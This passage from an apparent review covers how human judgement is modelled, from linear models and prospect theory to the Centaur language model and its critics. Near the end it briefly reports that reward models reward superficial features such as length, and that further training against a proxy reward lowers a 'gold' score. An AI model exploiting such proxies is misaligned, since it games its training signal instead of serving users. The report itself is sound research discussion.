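| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

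Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, or better, and equal weights did best of the four. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing which cues to look for and whether each one should raise or lower the estimate, but bad at combining them. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did.

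Random weights can do this well because quite different weights often rank cases in much the same order. If two cues are unrelated and on the same scale, a formula that counts the first cue double and one that counts the second cue double still correlate at 0.80. A model can therefore predict a medic's decisions well with weights that are not the medic's, so good fit alone doesn't show what the medic cares about, even if the medic makes no mistakes.

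### What remains when there is no outcome

For the thief and the bystander, there is no outcome to compare the medic's judgements with, so the researcher cannot calculate the lens model's achievement, predictability, matching or *C*. The researcher still has the fitted weights, the medic's consistency and the answers to any repeated cases. These could show that the medic treats helping as worth 1.6 points of severity, and does so fairly steadily, but not whether 1.6 is too much or too little.

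Goldberg recommended modelling judges in cases where outcomes are unavailable, and argued that a result found where researchers could check it should also hold where they could not. One of Goldberg's examples is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. The argument is reasonable there, because each caller either does or does not attempt suicide, whether or not the psychologist hears about it. It is much weaker for deciding how much a good deed should count in triage, where a more consistent medic is not obviously closer to a correct answer.

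The model might still improve on the medic by the medic's own standards. Most medics would presumably call it a mistake if they saw that they had ranked two identical casualties differently on different days. But if the casualties only looked identical on paper, the medic may have responded to something the description left out, and the model would then discard a reason along with the errors. The model would also preserve any lasting prejudice, so if a medic consistently gives drunk patients lower priority, the model will do so even more consistently.

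Researchers who study conflict also use the equation to compare two people, putting the second person's judgements where the outcome would go. *r*ₐ then measures how far the two people agree, *G* measures how similar their policies are, and *R*ₑ becomes the second person's consistency. Suppose two medics' ratings correlate at 0.49. They may have the same policy but apply it inconsistently (*G* = 1, with a consistency of 0.7 each), or they may have different policies and apply them consistently (*G* = 0.6, with a consistency of 0.9 each, which also gives 0.49). A written rule could help in the first case, because the disagreement is noise, or unwanted variation, but it would not resolve the second, where the medics differ over what should count.

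People can agree on a decision without agreeing on the weights. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard ammunition with hollow-point bullets, which they said would better stop a person from firing back. Civil liberties groups objected that the new bullets caused worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets and called in ballistics experts for support. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the value judgements from the technical ones. They asked policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, and arrived at three considerations: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. Since the policymakers could not agree on how much each consideration should count, Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally.

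The result was a bullet with more stopping power than the one in use and a lower risk of injuring people, and the city council adopted it. Equal weights worked, without showing whose values were right, partly because the police could have more stopping power without anyone accepting more injuries. A medic working alone with two casualties has no such option, since treating either one first makes the other wait.

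### Stated weights and fitted weights

Asking the medic to divide 100 points among the cues is quicker than having them rate 60 casualties, but the two methods often give different weights. The early research, which Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (1971), is usually taken to show that judges overstate their reliance on minor cues and understate their reliance on a few major ones. A medic may sincerely report weighing eight cues when three of them are enough to predict nearly every decision.

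This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people explain their choices with plausible theories, but the fitted weights may be wrong too. Researchers often report a weight as the share of the variation in judgements that a cue accounts for, and this share depends on the cases. If every casualty has a severity of 6 or 7, severity will appear unimportant in the analysis even if the medic cares about little else. When two cues are correlated, the regression may also attribute one cue's influence to the other. Part of the gap between stated and fitted weights may come from how researchers ask, since structured interviews worked well for most of the flight instructors.

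People may also struggle to express a policy as numbers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. After making some choices, the participants read five descriptions of ways to decide, including going with one's gut, choosing the option one would regret least, following if-then rules, and adding up weighted features. Many said that adding up weighted features was closest to what they had done. When the interviewers asked for the weights, participants could say only that one feature counted for more than another.

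Many participants also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. A stated weight may therefore reflect how a person thinks they should decide. Weights fitted to the person's past choices would better predict their next one. But if a developer wants a system whose decisions the person would defend, it is worth showing the person any gap between their stated and fitted weights, since they may prefer to change how they decide rather than the weights they stated.

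### Testing the weighted sum on kidney allocation

In a simple weighted sum, each extra unit of a cue counts the same as the last, and the effect of one cue does not depend on the others. Birnbaum (1976) found that the second condition did not hold for people's intuitive predictions. A cue had less effect when more cues were available, or when another cue was more reliable.

The way cues are scaled can affect whether a model predicts better than the judge it is based on. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict from financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and found that 77% of the officers did better than the models of their own judgements. Some of the ratios had a few extreme values, which can distort a weighted sum. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and fitted the models again, 72% of the models did better than the officers.

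The kidney interviews show that a weighted sum may also miss thresholds. Keswani and colleagues asked each participant to imagine sitting on a hospital committee and to choose between two patients in each of three cases, explaining their reasons as they went. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they could gain, their time on the waiting list, their number of dependents and their criminal record. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature unevenly. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it approached five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

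Participants simplified hard choices in different ways. Some ignored small differences and then based their decision on a single feature, and others gave each patient points. In one case, one participant chose the patient with more years to gain, while another said the pros and cons cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longer.

Some participants had no settled policy to capture. Four changed their opinions during the interview, including one who had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter and then found them relevant as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some said that more information might change their decision. If someone changes their opinion partway through, a single set of weights fitted to all their decisions would average the two opinions and wouldn't describe either one accurately.

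These are still people's own accounts of their reasoning, given over only three choices each, so they may include some of the plausible theories that Nisbett and Wilson warned about. A stronger test is whether a model with thresholds predicts people's choices better than one without. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that works in two stages. It first converts each feature into a score using a rule learned from the person's choices. The rule may be a threshold, a curve that flattens out or a straight line, and it may change with the value of one other feature. The model then adds up the scores and compares the patients. When no feature alters the rule for another,

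probability of choosing patient A = σ(Σ [*h*ᵢ(Aᵢ) − *h*ᵢ(Bᵢ)]),

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two patients' values for feature *i*, *h*ᵢ is the learned rule for that feature, Σ means adding up over all the features, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the total into a probability. If every *h*ᵢ simply multiplies the feature by a fixed weight, this becomes an ordinary logistic regression.

Cousins and colleagues fitted models separately to each of 55 people who had chosen between pairs of kidney patients over ten days. Fifteen people in one study made about 383 usable choices each, and 40 in another made about 330. The researchers trained the models on 70% of each person's choices and tested them on the rest. In the first study, a two-stage model and logistic regression both predicted 90% of choices correctly. In the second, they predicted 90% and 89% respectively. The two-stage model had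 a clearer lead on five simulated decision-makers, which the researchers had programmed with thresholds and other shortcuts that people described in interviews. It predicted 89% of the simulated choices correctly, against 85% for logistic regression.

For real people, the more realistic model was barely more accurate. Most people's rules may be close to a weighted sum, or the choices may not have been enough to distinguish the two models. The patients had zero, one or two dependents, so someone who cares only whether a patient has any will choose differently from someone who counts them mainly when one patient has one and the other has two. Cousins and colleagues also left out the pairs participants had seen repeatedly, because these were not a random sample. The accuracy figures therefore do not show how many of the remaining errors come from people contradicting themselves.

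The two-stage model does offer a description that a person can examine. For one participant, it was right 78% of the time and logistic regression 76%, a difference too small to separate them. But the two-stage model's learned rules suggested that this participant considered almost only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and considered the years of life gained only when a patient had none. Logistic regression gave just one weight per feature. Cousins and colleagues argue that such descriptions matter most where there is no ground truth, because the person then has to check the reasoning instead of the answer. The participant could accept the rule about dependents, or decide on reflection that a second child should count.

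Researchers don't yet know whether people would understand these descriptions or recognise themselves in them, and Cousins and colleagues call for user studies to find out. Their model also leaves out some influences on people's choices. For example, it assumes that swapping the patients' positions on the screen would make no difference, although position seems to have swayed the shoppers who compared identical stockings. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real choices break such assumptions, and ask whether a system built this way would follow the process people use or an idealised version of it. A developer would need to include the effect of position to predict people's choices, but few people would want position to influence who gets a kidney.

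## Predicting choices, from equations to language models

A regression fits weights to whatever cues the researcher supplies. Theories of choice specify in advance how people evaluate options, leaving only a few numbers to estimate. Psychologists and economists have tested these theories mostly on gambles. Unlike a triage case, a gamble has exact odds, but it too can lack a right answer, because how much risk to take depends on how much a person minds losing.

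### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have. In the 1992 version, the value of gaining *x* dollars is

*v*(*x*) = *x*⁰·⁸⁸,

and the value of losing *x* dollars is −2.25 × *x*⁰·⁸⁸. The power of 0.88 makes each extra dollar matter slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 makes a loss hurt more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. People also treat the probability *p* of a gain as if it were

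*w*(*p*) = *p*⁰·⁶¹ / (*p*⁰·⁶¹ + (1 − *p*)⁰·⁶¹)¹·⁶⁴,

which turns 10% into about 19% and 90% into about 71%. Unlikely gains therefore count for more than their odds justify, and likely ones for less.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, use the example of a choice between $27 for sure and a gamble that pays $25 with a probability of 90% and $92 with a probability of 10%. Prospect theory evaluates it as follows:

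1. The sure $27 has a value of 27⁰·⁸⁸, or about 18.2.
2. Within the gamble, $25 has a value of 17.0 and $92 has a value of 53.5.
3. The $92 gets the weight for 10%, which is 0.186. The gamble pays at least $25 whatever happens, so the $25 gets the rest of the weight, 0.814.
4. The gamble is worth 0.814 × 17.0 + 0.186 × 53.5, or about 23.8.

The theory predicts that a person with these parameters will choose the gamble, which also has the higher average winnings ($31.70 against $27). They would want about $37 for sure to give it up, which is more than its average, because the extra weight on the 10% chance more than makes up for the declining value of large sums.

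The same person would refuse a coin toss to win or lose $100, and would risk the $100 only if the prize rose to about $270. These predictions use median parameters from 25 graduate students, so they may fit another person badly.

On its own, the theory predicts that everyone with these parameters will take the gamble every time. To predict a probability instead, researchers can put the difference between the two values through the same S-shaped function that Cousins and colleagues used for kidney patients. If they first multiply the difference of 5.6 by a sensitivity of 0.16, the predicted chance of choosing the gamble is 71%.

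Prospect theory could describe a medic's attitude to an operation that might save or kill a patient. It has no term for whether a casualty deserves help, so it would need additions to cover the choice between the thief and the bystander.

### Evidence accumulation

Prospect theory also leaves out how long a choice takes. Evidence accumulation models predict the choice and its speed together. In the best-known one, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, a running total starts at zero, halfway between two boundaries. Each boundary stands for one option. Three quantities determine what happens next:

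- **Drift** is the average speed at which the total moves towards one boundary. It is high when one option is clearly more attractive.
- **Noise** is random variation that pushes the total back and forth as it drifts.
- The **boundary** is how far the total must travel before the person commits to an option. A cautious person has a distant boundary.

The person chooses whichever option's boundary the total reaches first. The time it takes to get there, plus a roughly constant time for reading the options and pressing a key, is the response time. If *d* is the drift, *b* the distance to each boundary and *s* the size of the noise, then

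probability of choosing the favoured option = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*db*/*s*²)),

average decision time = (*b*/*d*) × tanh(*db*/*s*²),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With *s* set to 1 and time in seconds, the equations give these results:

| | Drift | Boundary | Chooses the favoured option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference, cautious | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
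| Weak preference, cautious | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| Clear preference, hasty | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 s |

The cautious person with a weak preference and the hasty person with a clear one make the same choices equally often, but the cautious person takes four times as long. A researcher who records only choices cannot tell them apart. This matters when modelling a medic, because a weak preference may reflect a close case, whereas a hasty medic might reverse the decision given another half-second. The model also explains how a medic can rank the same two casualties differently on different days even if what they care about has not changed.

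The model suits choices that people make in about a second, in a single step. Klein's fire commanders used a more complicated process, in which they imagined an action, found a flaw and adjusted the action. Researchers also need another theory to determine the drift, which they might, for example, make proportional to the difference between two prospect theory values.

### Learning the functions from data

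Kahneman and Tversky chose the shapes of their functions and estimated only the parameters. With enough data on people's choices, a neural network can learn the shapes too. Joshua Peterson and colleagues did this in 2021 with choices13k, a dataset of about 13,000 different choices between gambles. It records the proportion of people who chose each option, and Zhu and colleagues call it the largest available dataset of risky choices.

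*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that a network trained on these problems captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. The network learned prospect theory's S-shaped value function without being given it, which is good evidence for that part of the theory. But it also showed that the value people attach to an outcome depends on context, whereas in prospect theory $25 has a value of 17.0 whatever the other option offers.

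The best of the networks, called Mixture of Theories, lets the functions vary with the problem. Its mean squared error was 0.0113, so its predicted proportions were typically off by about 11 percentage points. A version of prospect theory with functions learned by a network had an error of 0.0204, or about 14 points. Most of prospect theory holds up in this comparison, but badly chosen parameters can't explain the remaining gap, because the network was free to choose the best functions.

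These networks take lists of probabilities and payoffs as input, so they could not process a description of two casualties. A network trained on gambles would also be useless for predicting which of three objects someone will pick as the odd one out.

### Centaur, one model for 160 experiments

Language models can process any experiment that can be described in words. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used this to build Centaur, a single model for predicting behaviour across many kinds of experiment. They first converted 160 psychology experiments into text, creating a dataset called Psych-101 that contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's session, with the instructions, what the person saw on each trial, the key they pressed and any feedback they received. The tasks included choosing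 between slot machines with unknown payouts, remembering letters, sorting shapes by a hidden rule and predicting the weather from tarot cards.

Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Binz and colleagues left these unchanged and added small adapters. Much of a language model's computation is multiplication by large tables of numbers, and an adapter adds a correction to each table. The correction is the product of two thin tables, so it needs few new parameters. A table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67 million numbers, while the two thin tables that adjust it have about 131,000 in total. Together, the adapters add 0.15% to the model's size, so Centaur's command of language comes almost entirely from Llama.

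Language models normally learn to predict each successive piece of text. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict only the choices people made, though it still read the instructions, options and feedback.

### How well Centaur predicts people

The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. For each test choice, they took the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. The average of these values is the negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. Raising *e* to the power of minus this average turns it back into a typical probability.

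| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Typical probability given to the person's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the added training | 0.58 | 56% |

The last column shows how much probability a model gives to the options people chose, not the share of choices it predicts correctly. With two options, a model that always gave 64% to the chosen one would predict every choice correctly. Guessing between two options gives 50%.

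The specialised models included prospect theory for gambles and models of learning for the slot machines. Centaur did better than them in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had such a model. Over 100 choices, its average lead of seven percentage points makes the observed sequence about 440,000 times as probable under Centaur as under the specialised models, though Centaur would still often be wrong about the next choice.

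Three further tests used experiments outside Psych-101. One changed only the story of a Psych-101 task in which people choose a spaceship, arrive at a planet and ask an alien for treasure, learning over time which choices are rewarded. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a version with magic carpets. Its negative log-likelihood was 0.51, against 0.61 for a specialised model and 0.63 for Llama.

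Another test changed the structure by giving people three options in a slot-machine task. Psych-101 had versions with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur scored 0.42, Llama 0.62 and the specialised model 0.98. Guessing among three options would score 1.10, so the specialised model did little better than chance and was a weak baseline.

To test the models in a new domain, the researchers used logical reasoning questions based on the US law school admission test, having kept logical reasoning out of the training data. Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 19% and 15% for the answers people gave. Training on other experiments had helped Centaur, but neither model came close to predicting people's answers. According to The New York Times (2025), Centaur tended to get right the questions that people got right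 and to fail on those they found hard. This is a success for a model of human judgement, although it would be a defect in a legal adviser.

Centaur's uncertainty also predicted how long people took to respond. People tended to respond more slowly when Centaur's probabilities were spread evenly over the options, as evidence accumulation models predict. A statistical model using Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% using the specialised models' uncertainty and 75% using Llama's. These percentages include variation explained by steady differences between the groups in the data, so uncertainty alone explains less.

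Predicting a person's next choice is easier when the model has seen their earlier ones, so Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play three games from start to finish, feeding its own choices back to it. In one slot-machine game it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. In the spaceship game, its simulated players varied much as real players do. Some planned ahead, some repeated choices that had been rewarded before, and others mixed the two.

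*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports less human-like behaviour in simulations. One test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule then changes without warning. Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, kept following old rules, and abandoned rules that were still working, much more often than people did. A specialised model also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

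A larger test gave a more favourable result. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted responses an average of 0.28 standard deviations better than the model it started from. That is a small to moderate effect, and an average can hide failures such as the one on card sorting.

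The same researchers found that the standard training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people. The gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the older Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. One likely reason is that assistant training rewards correct answers, and people often give incorrect ones. The most capable assistant may therefore not be the best starting point for a developer who wants to imitate human choices.

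### Prediction without a mechanism

Many cognitive scientists object to treating Centaur as a model of the mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) accept that Psych-101 is valuable but argue that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human cognition. In a test of short-term memory, it recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. It could also be prompted to respond in one millisecond. Cathleen O'Grady reported both figures in an article for *Science*, which Kritik Bakis (2025) republished as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*.

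The digit result arises because Centaur, like other language models, can copy the digits from the text it reads, whereas a person has to hold them in memory. Training on normal memory experiments can teach a model where people usually make mistakes, but it does not remove the ability to copy. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same correct time as an analogue one. Opening the digital clock would not teach anyone how the analogue clock's gears work.

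Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Not Even Wrong* that no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to retrieve simply because time has passed. Centaur could probably learn to predict invented data in which this happened. A model that could fit both the invented results and the real ones does not explain why people produce the real ones.

A year later, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argued in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* that Centaur performs one task rather than 160. People remember letters in one experiment and weigh gambles in another, but Centaur always reads the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts how it continues. On this view, its breadth comes from the researchers who turned all the experiments into text.

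In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model needs Centaur's training to predict choices well. They gave other language models information about the structure of the spaceship task without training them on it. These models came close to Centaur's fit, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. The result covers only one task, a famous one that may have appeared in the models' training data, but it weakens the case for inferring a human-like process from a good fit.

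Centaur's creators concede part of this. When The New York Times asked whether the system pointed to a new theory of the mind, Marcel Binz, the lead researcher, said it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box." He hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories. Their published paper also treats a unified theory as the next step, and Orr and colleagues note that an earlier draft made a stronger claim.

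The paper shows how a benchmark can lead to a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively. The experts' reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. Binz and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, to explain people's choices. Its proposed explanation was that people chose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert.

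The researchers turned this explanation into a formula. On a measure of fit where lower is better, it scored 181.7, which was better than the three strategies in the original study but far worse than Centaur's 72.5. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. For example, some chose a product that the first and fourth experts liked over one that the second, third and fourth liked. They therefore replaced the strict order of the two rules with a weighted average of both, and the score improved to 71.7.

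The final formula predicts as well as Centaur, and anyone can read it. This is a good response to the criticism that Centaur cannot help explain behaviour, although the researchers spotted the pattern and measured the improvement in the same experiment. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes a more automated version, in which AI agents propose theories and run experiments on behaviour that Centaur simulates. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and found that theories from simulated data can carry over to humans.

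A model doesn't need a mechanism to predict choices in a familiar experiment, but a theory helps in conditions nobody has tested. A theory of memory, for example, would predict that nobody recalls 256 digits, even if no experiment had ever tried a list that long. Without a theory, researchers can only find out where a model's predictions fail by testing them there.

### Does Centaur use the instructions?

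People's choices often follow patterns that have little to do with the task. Someone who has pressed the same key five times may be likely to press it again. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models came from such patterns. Centaur beat those models in some tasks even with no description of the task, and fell behind them in others when Xie and Zhu removed the record of earlier choices.

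Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, examined the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They altered the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what each person saw, chose and received. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- They removed everything except the choices. Centaur beat the specialised models on two tasks.
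- They replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, whatever else the text contained. Centaur did not start predicting J every time, and again beat the specialised models on all four tasks.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on statistical cues. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so the instructions and other details had some effect.

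The order to press J is also a weaker test than it appears, because the altered transcript still showed a person pressing other keys. Anyone predicting that person's next choice would reasonably conclude that they were ignoring the order. To test whether Centaur follows a change in instructions, researchers would need people who had received the new instructions and acted on them.

In *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks could not refute the whole approach but were enough to shift the burden of proof. Live Science also asked Centaur's creators about the findings but had received no response by publication.

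Oh and Gobet carried out a broader test on eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101 in the same way as Centaur. They removed information step by step in 27 experiments and measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

retention = (score for guessing − score with altered text) / (score for guessing − score with original text),

where the scores are negative log-likelihoods. A retention of 1 means that the model lost nothing, and 0 means that it did no better than guessing.

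| Text given to the model | Retention |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with options and feedback replaced by vague words such as "a shape" | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and the earlier choices only | −0.26 |

The models predicted choices almost as well without the instructions, but lost almost all of their predictive performance when the options and results were hidden. Earlier choices alone were therefore not enough to predict well on average, although they may have been for some tasks in the smaller studies. Performance may have fallen partly because the altered text was unlike anything in training. The unfamiliar text could also have led the models to make confident but wrong predictions, which would explain why they did worse than guessing.

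In another check, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely affected predictions in a task where order should not matter, picking the odd one out of three unrelated objects. It did affect them in a task where each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer.

The remaining worry is that a model could manage without the instructions in most of these experiments, because a reader could work out the task from the options and feedback. Instructions matter much more when they change. If a hospital told its medics to stop considering age in triage, their decisions would change immediately. A model that relied on past cases would keep predicting decisions under the old policy until it had seen enough new ones.

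### Training a model to explain choices

Zhu and colleagues trained a language model to write an explanation before predicting what proportion of people would choose each gamble, whereas Centaur gives no reasons for its predictions. They started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about a tenth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B, and used problems from choices13k.

For each problem, the model produced 12 different answers, each with an explanation and a prediction. The main part of the reward was

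reward = 1 − |predicted proportion − actual proportion|.

If 71% of people chose the gamble, an answer predicting 60% received a reward of 0.89, and one predicting 30% received 0.59. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A second, smaller reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning before its prediction. Nobody graded the content of the reasoning during training, so it could improve only by leading to better predictions.

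Zhu and colleagues compared this with two ways of training the model to predict the proportions directly. All three methods used the same 13,102 problems for training and 1,462 for testing.

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then prediction | 0.0148 | 12.2 |
| Direct training | 0.0144 | 12.0 |
| Direct training in the style of Centaur | 0.0155 | 12.4 |
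| Mixture of Theories (2021) | 0.0113 | 10.6 |

The differences between the three new methods were not statistically significant. Writing explanations therefore neither improved nor harmed the predictions by a detectable amount, though it took much more computation. None of the three matched the earlier network, which had the advantage of receiving the probabilities and payoffs as numbers instead of text. (A later section considers whether written reasoning improves judgement.)

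The explanations usually compared the average winnings of each option, then covered how people feel about risk. Expected value and risk aversion were the most common ideas, each making up roughly 29% to 36% of the steps. Loss aversion and a preference for certainty also appeared. Zhu and colleagues suggest that researchers may have paid too much attention to irrationality, since calculating averages seems to explain so much of what people choose.

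### Do the explanations describe human thinking?

Zhu and colleagues swapped explanations between the trained and untrained models. This and other checks suggested that better explanations contributed to better predictions. They also repeated the training with artificial choices that always favoured the option with the higher average winnings, and the explanations shifted towards calculating and comparing averages, as they should if they reflect how the choices were made.

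But this is evidence about how the model reaches its prediction, and people might reach the same choice differently. Multiplying $92 by 10% gives the model a useful number for predicting the crowd, even if most of the crowd did no multiplication and just thought $92 was worth a try. The actual proportion also combines people who may have had different reasons, and no individual decides by estimating what 71% of others would do.

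The rule that produced the artificial choices did not include risk aversion, yet the model still sometimes mentioned it. Zhu and colleagues suspect this happened because the prompt still described the task as one about human choices. Nisbett and Wilson's participants made a similar mistake when they attributed their choices to causes that would normally be plausible. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about why people take risks, so it can easily produce a plausible explanation. Rewarding accurate predictions removes such an explanation only if it makes the predictions worse.

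Training on predictions also cannot easily give a model a theory it lacked to begin with. Zhu and colleagues say that a model trained on text from before prospect theory would probably not have discovered the theory this way. When they tried a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, its explanations failed to calculate and compare the average winnings, and its predictions were significantly worse than with direct training. Direct training worked about as well for this model as for the larger one, so a model can predict people's choices between gambles without being able to explain them sensibly.

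The explanations are best treated as hypotheses. A researcher could turn one into a formula and test it, as Binz and colleagues did with DeepSeek-R1's account of the product ratings. Another option is to look for cases where two explanations predict different choices. Response times could also help test the explanations. If people really calculate averages, they should take longer to choose when the numbers are awkward than when they are round, even when the averages are equally far apart.

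### From laboratory choices to expert dilemmas

Most of the choices in these studies come from brief laboratory tasks with small stakes, where the researcher supplies the options and usually all the relevant facts. A nurse caring for a newborn, by contrast, has to notice that something is wrong before there is a choice to make. Psych-101 also leaves out experiments that cannot be described in words, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge that its participants come mainly from rich Western countries.

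The test closest to the case of the thief and the bystander came from the Moral Machine, a website where members of the public decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. It was one of six further experiments that Centaur had not been trained on, and Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted people's behaviour well in all six. This suggests that the approach can extend to moral choices. But the participants were choosing between imaginary groups of strangers, without a medic's training, responsibility or time pressure.

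A model for medics would also have far less to learn from. The kidney studies collected a few hundred choices from each person, and few hospitals could ask their staff for more. Oh and Gobet found that adding more participants from the same experiments brought diminishing gains, and that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on familiar experiments. The models differed much more on 18 experiments from outside the training data, where only three of their 14 trained models beat the best model with no training on human choices. Training on gambles and slot machines may therefore do little to help a developer predict triage decisions, and could even make the predictions worse.

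These datasets also do not follow the same person from one experiment to another, so nobody can use them to find out whether someone who is cautious with money is also cautious with patients. When Binz and colleagues gave language models details such as a participant's age, gender, nationality and education, the models' predictions of that person's responses hardly changed. A record of the person's own earlier choices in the same kind of task helps prediction most. For a medic, this means earlier decisions about casualties.

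## Training AI to judge where answers cannot be checked

Reinforcement learning has advanced fastest on problems where a program can mark the output, partly because training needs so many marks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question 16 times so that training could favour the better attempts. At that rate, one pass through 20,000 questions needs 320,000 marks. A proof checker or a set of software tests supplies them at almost no cost. It always gives the same output the same mark, and confident wording cannot make a failed proof pass. If the tests are thorough, a higher score means more correct answers, so developers can keep training for as long as the score rises.

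No program can mark a triage decision or a research idea in this way. People can, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree. Developers therefore build a substitute for human judges from people's comparisons, written criteria or records of past decisions.

### Comparing two outputs

People often find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to score either one, and they don't have to give a reason. This makes comparisons a convenient way to collect intuitive judgements. A developer shows people many pairs, records their choices and fits a reward model that gives every output a score. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a predicted choice. If output A scores *a* and output B scores *b*, then

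probability that a person chooses A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)).

Suppose the reward model gives one short passage of fiction a score of 2.0 and another a score of 1.2. Then *b* − *a* is −0.8, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.449), or 0.69, so the predicted probability that someone chooses the first passage is 69%. If they choose the second, training moves the two scores closer together. Over thousands of pairs, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities best fit people's choices.

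The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. A score of 2.0 shows that people tend to prefer a passage to one that scores 1.2, but not that the passage is good. A single score also cannot represent groups with opposite tastes, such as the trained and general readers who disagreed about imitations of celebrated authors.

Developers commonly use these scores to train assistants, but the scores are only an estimate of what people would choose. According to Gunjal and colleagues, reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting, as well as the biases of the people who made the comparisons. If people chose the longer answer in most pairs because it was more thorough, the reward model may learn to reward length, and training will then produce long answers whether or not they are thorough. *RubricArmor*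 (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Leo Gao and colleagues used a separate "gold" reward model to represent the true goal. Beyond a certain point, further training against the ordinary reward model lowered the gold score.

### Scoring against written criteria

A rubric lists weighted criteria for quality, and a model grader checks an output against them. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as a training signal. In one version, the reward is the weight of the criteria that an answer meets divided by the total weight. In another, the grader reads the criteria and gives the answer one overall score.

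A small model trained with the physicians' rubrics, using the overall mark, scored 34.8% on new HealthBench conversations. Rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers worked about as well (35.9%). A model trained with a grader that marked each answer out of ten, without criteria, scored only 23.9%.

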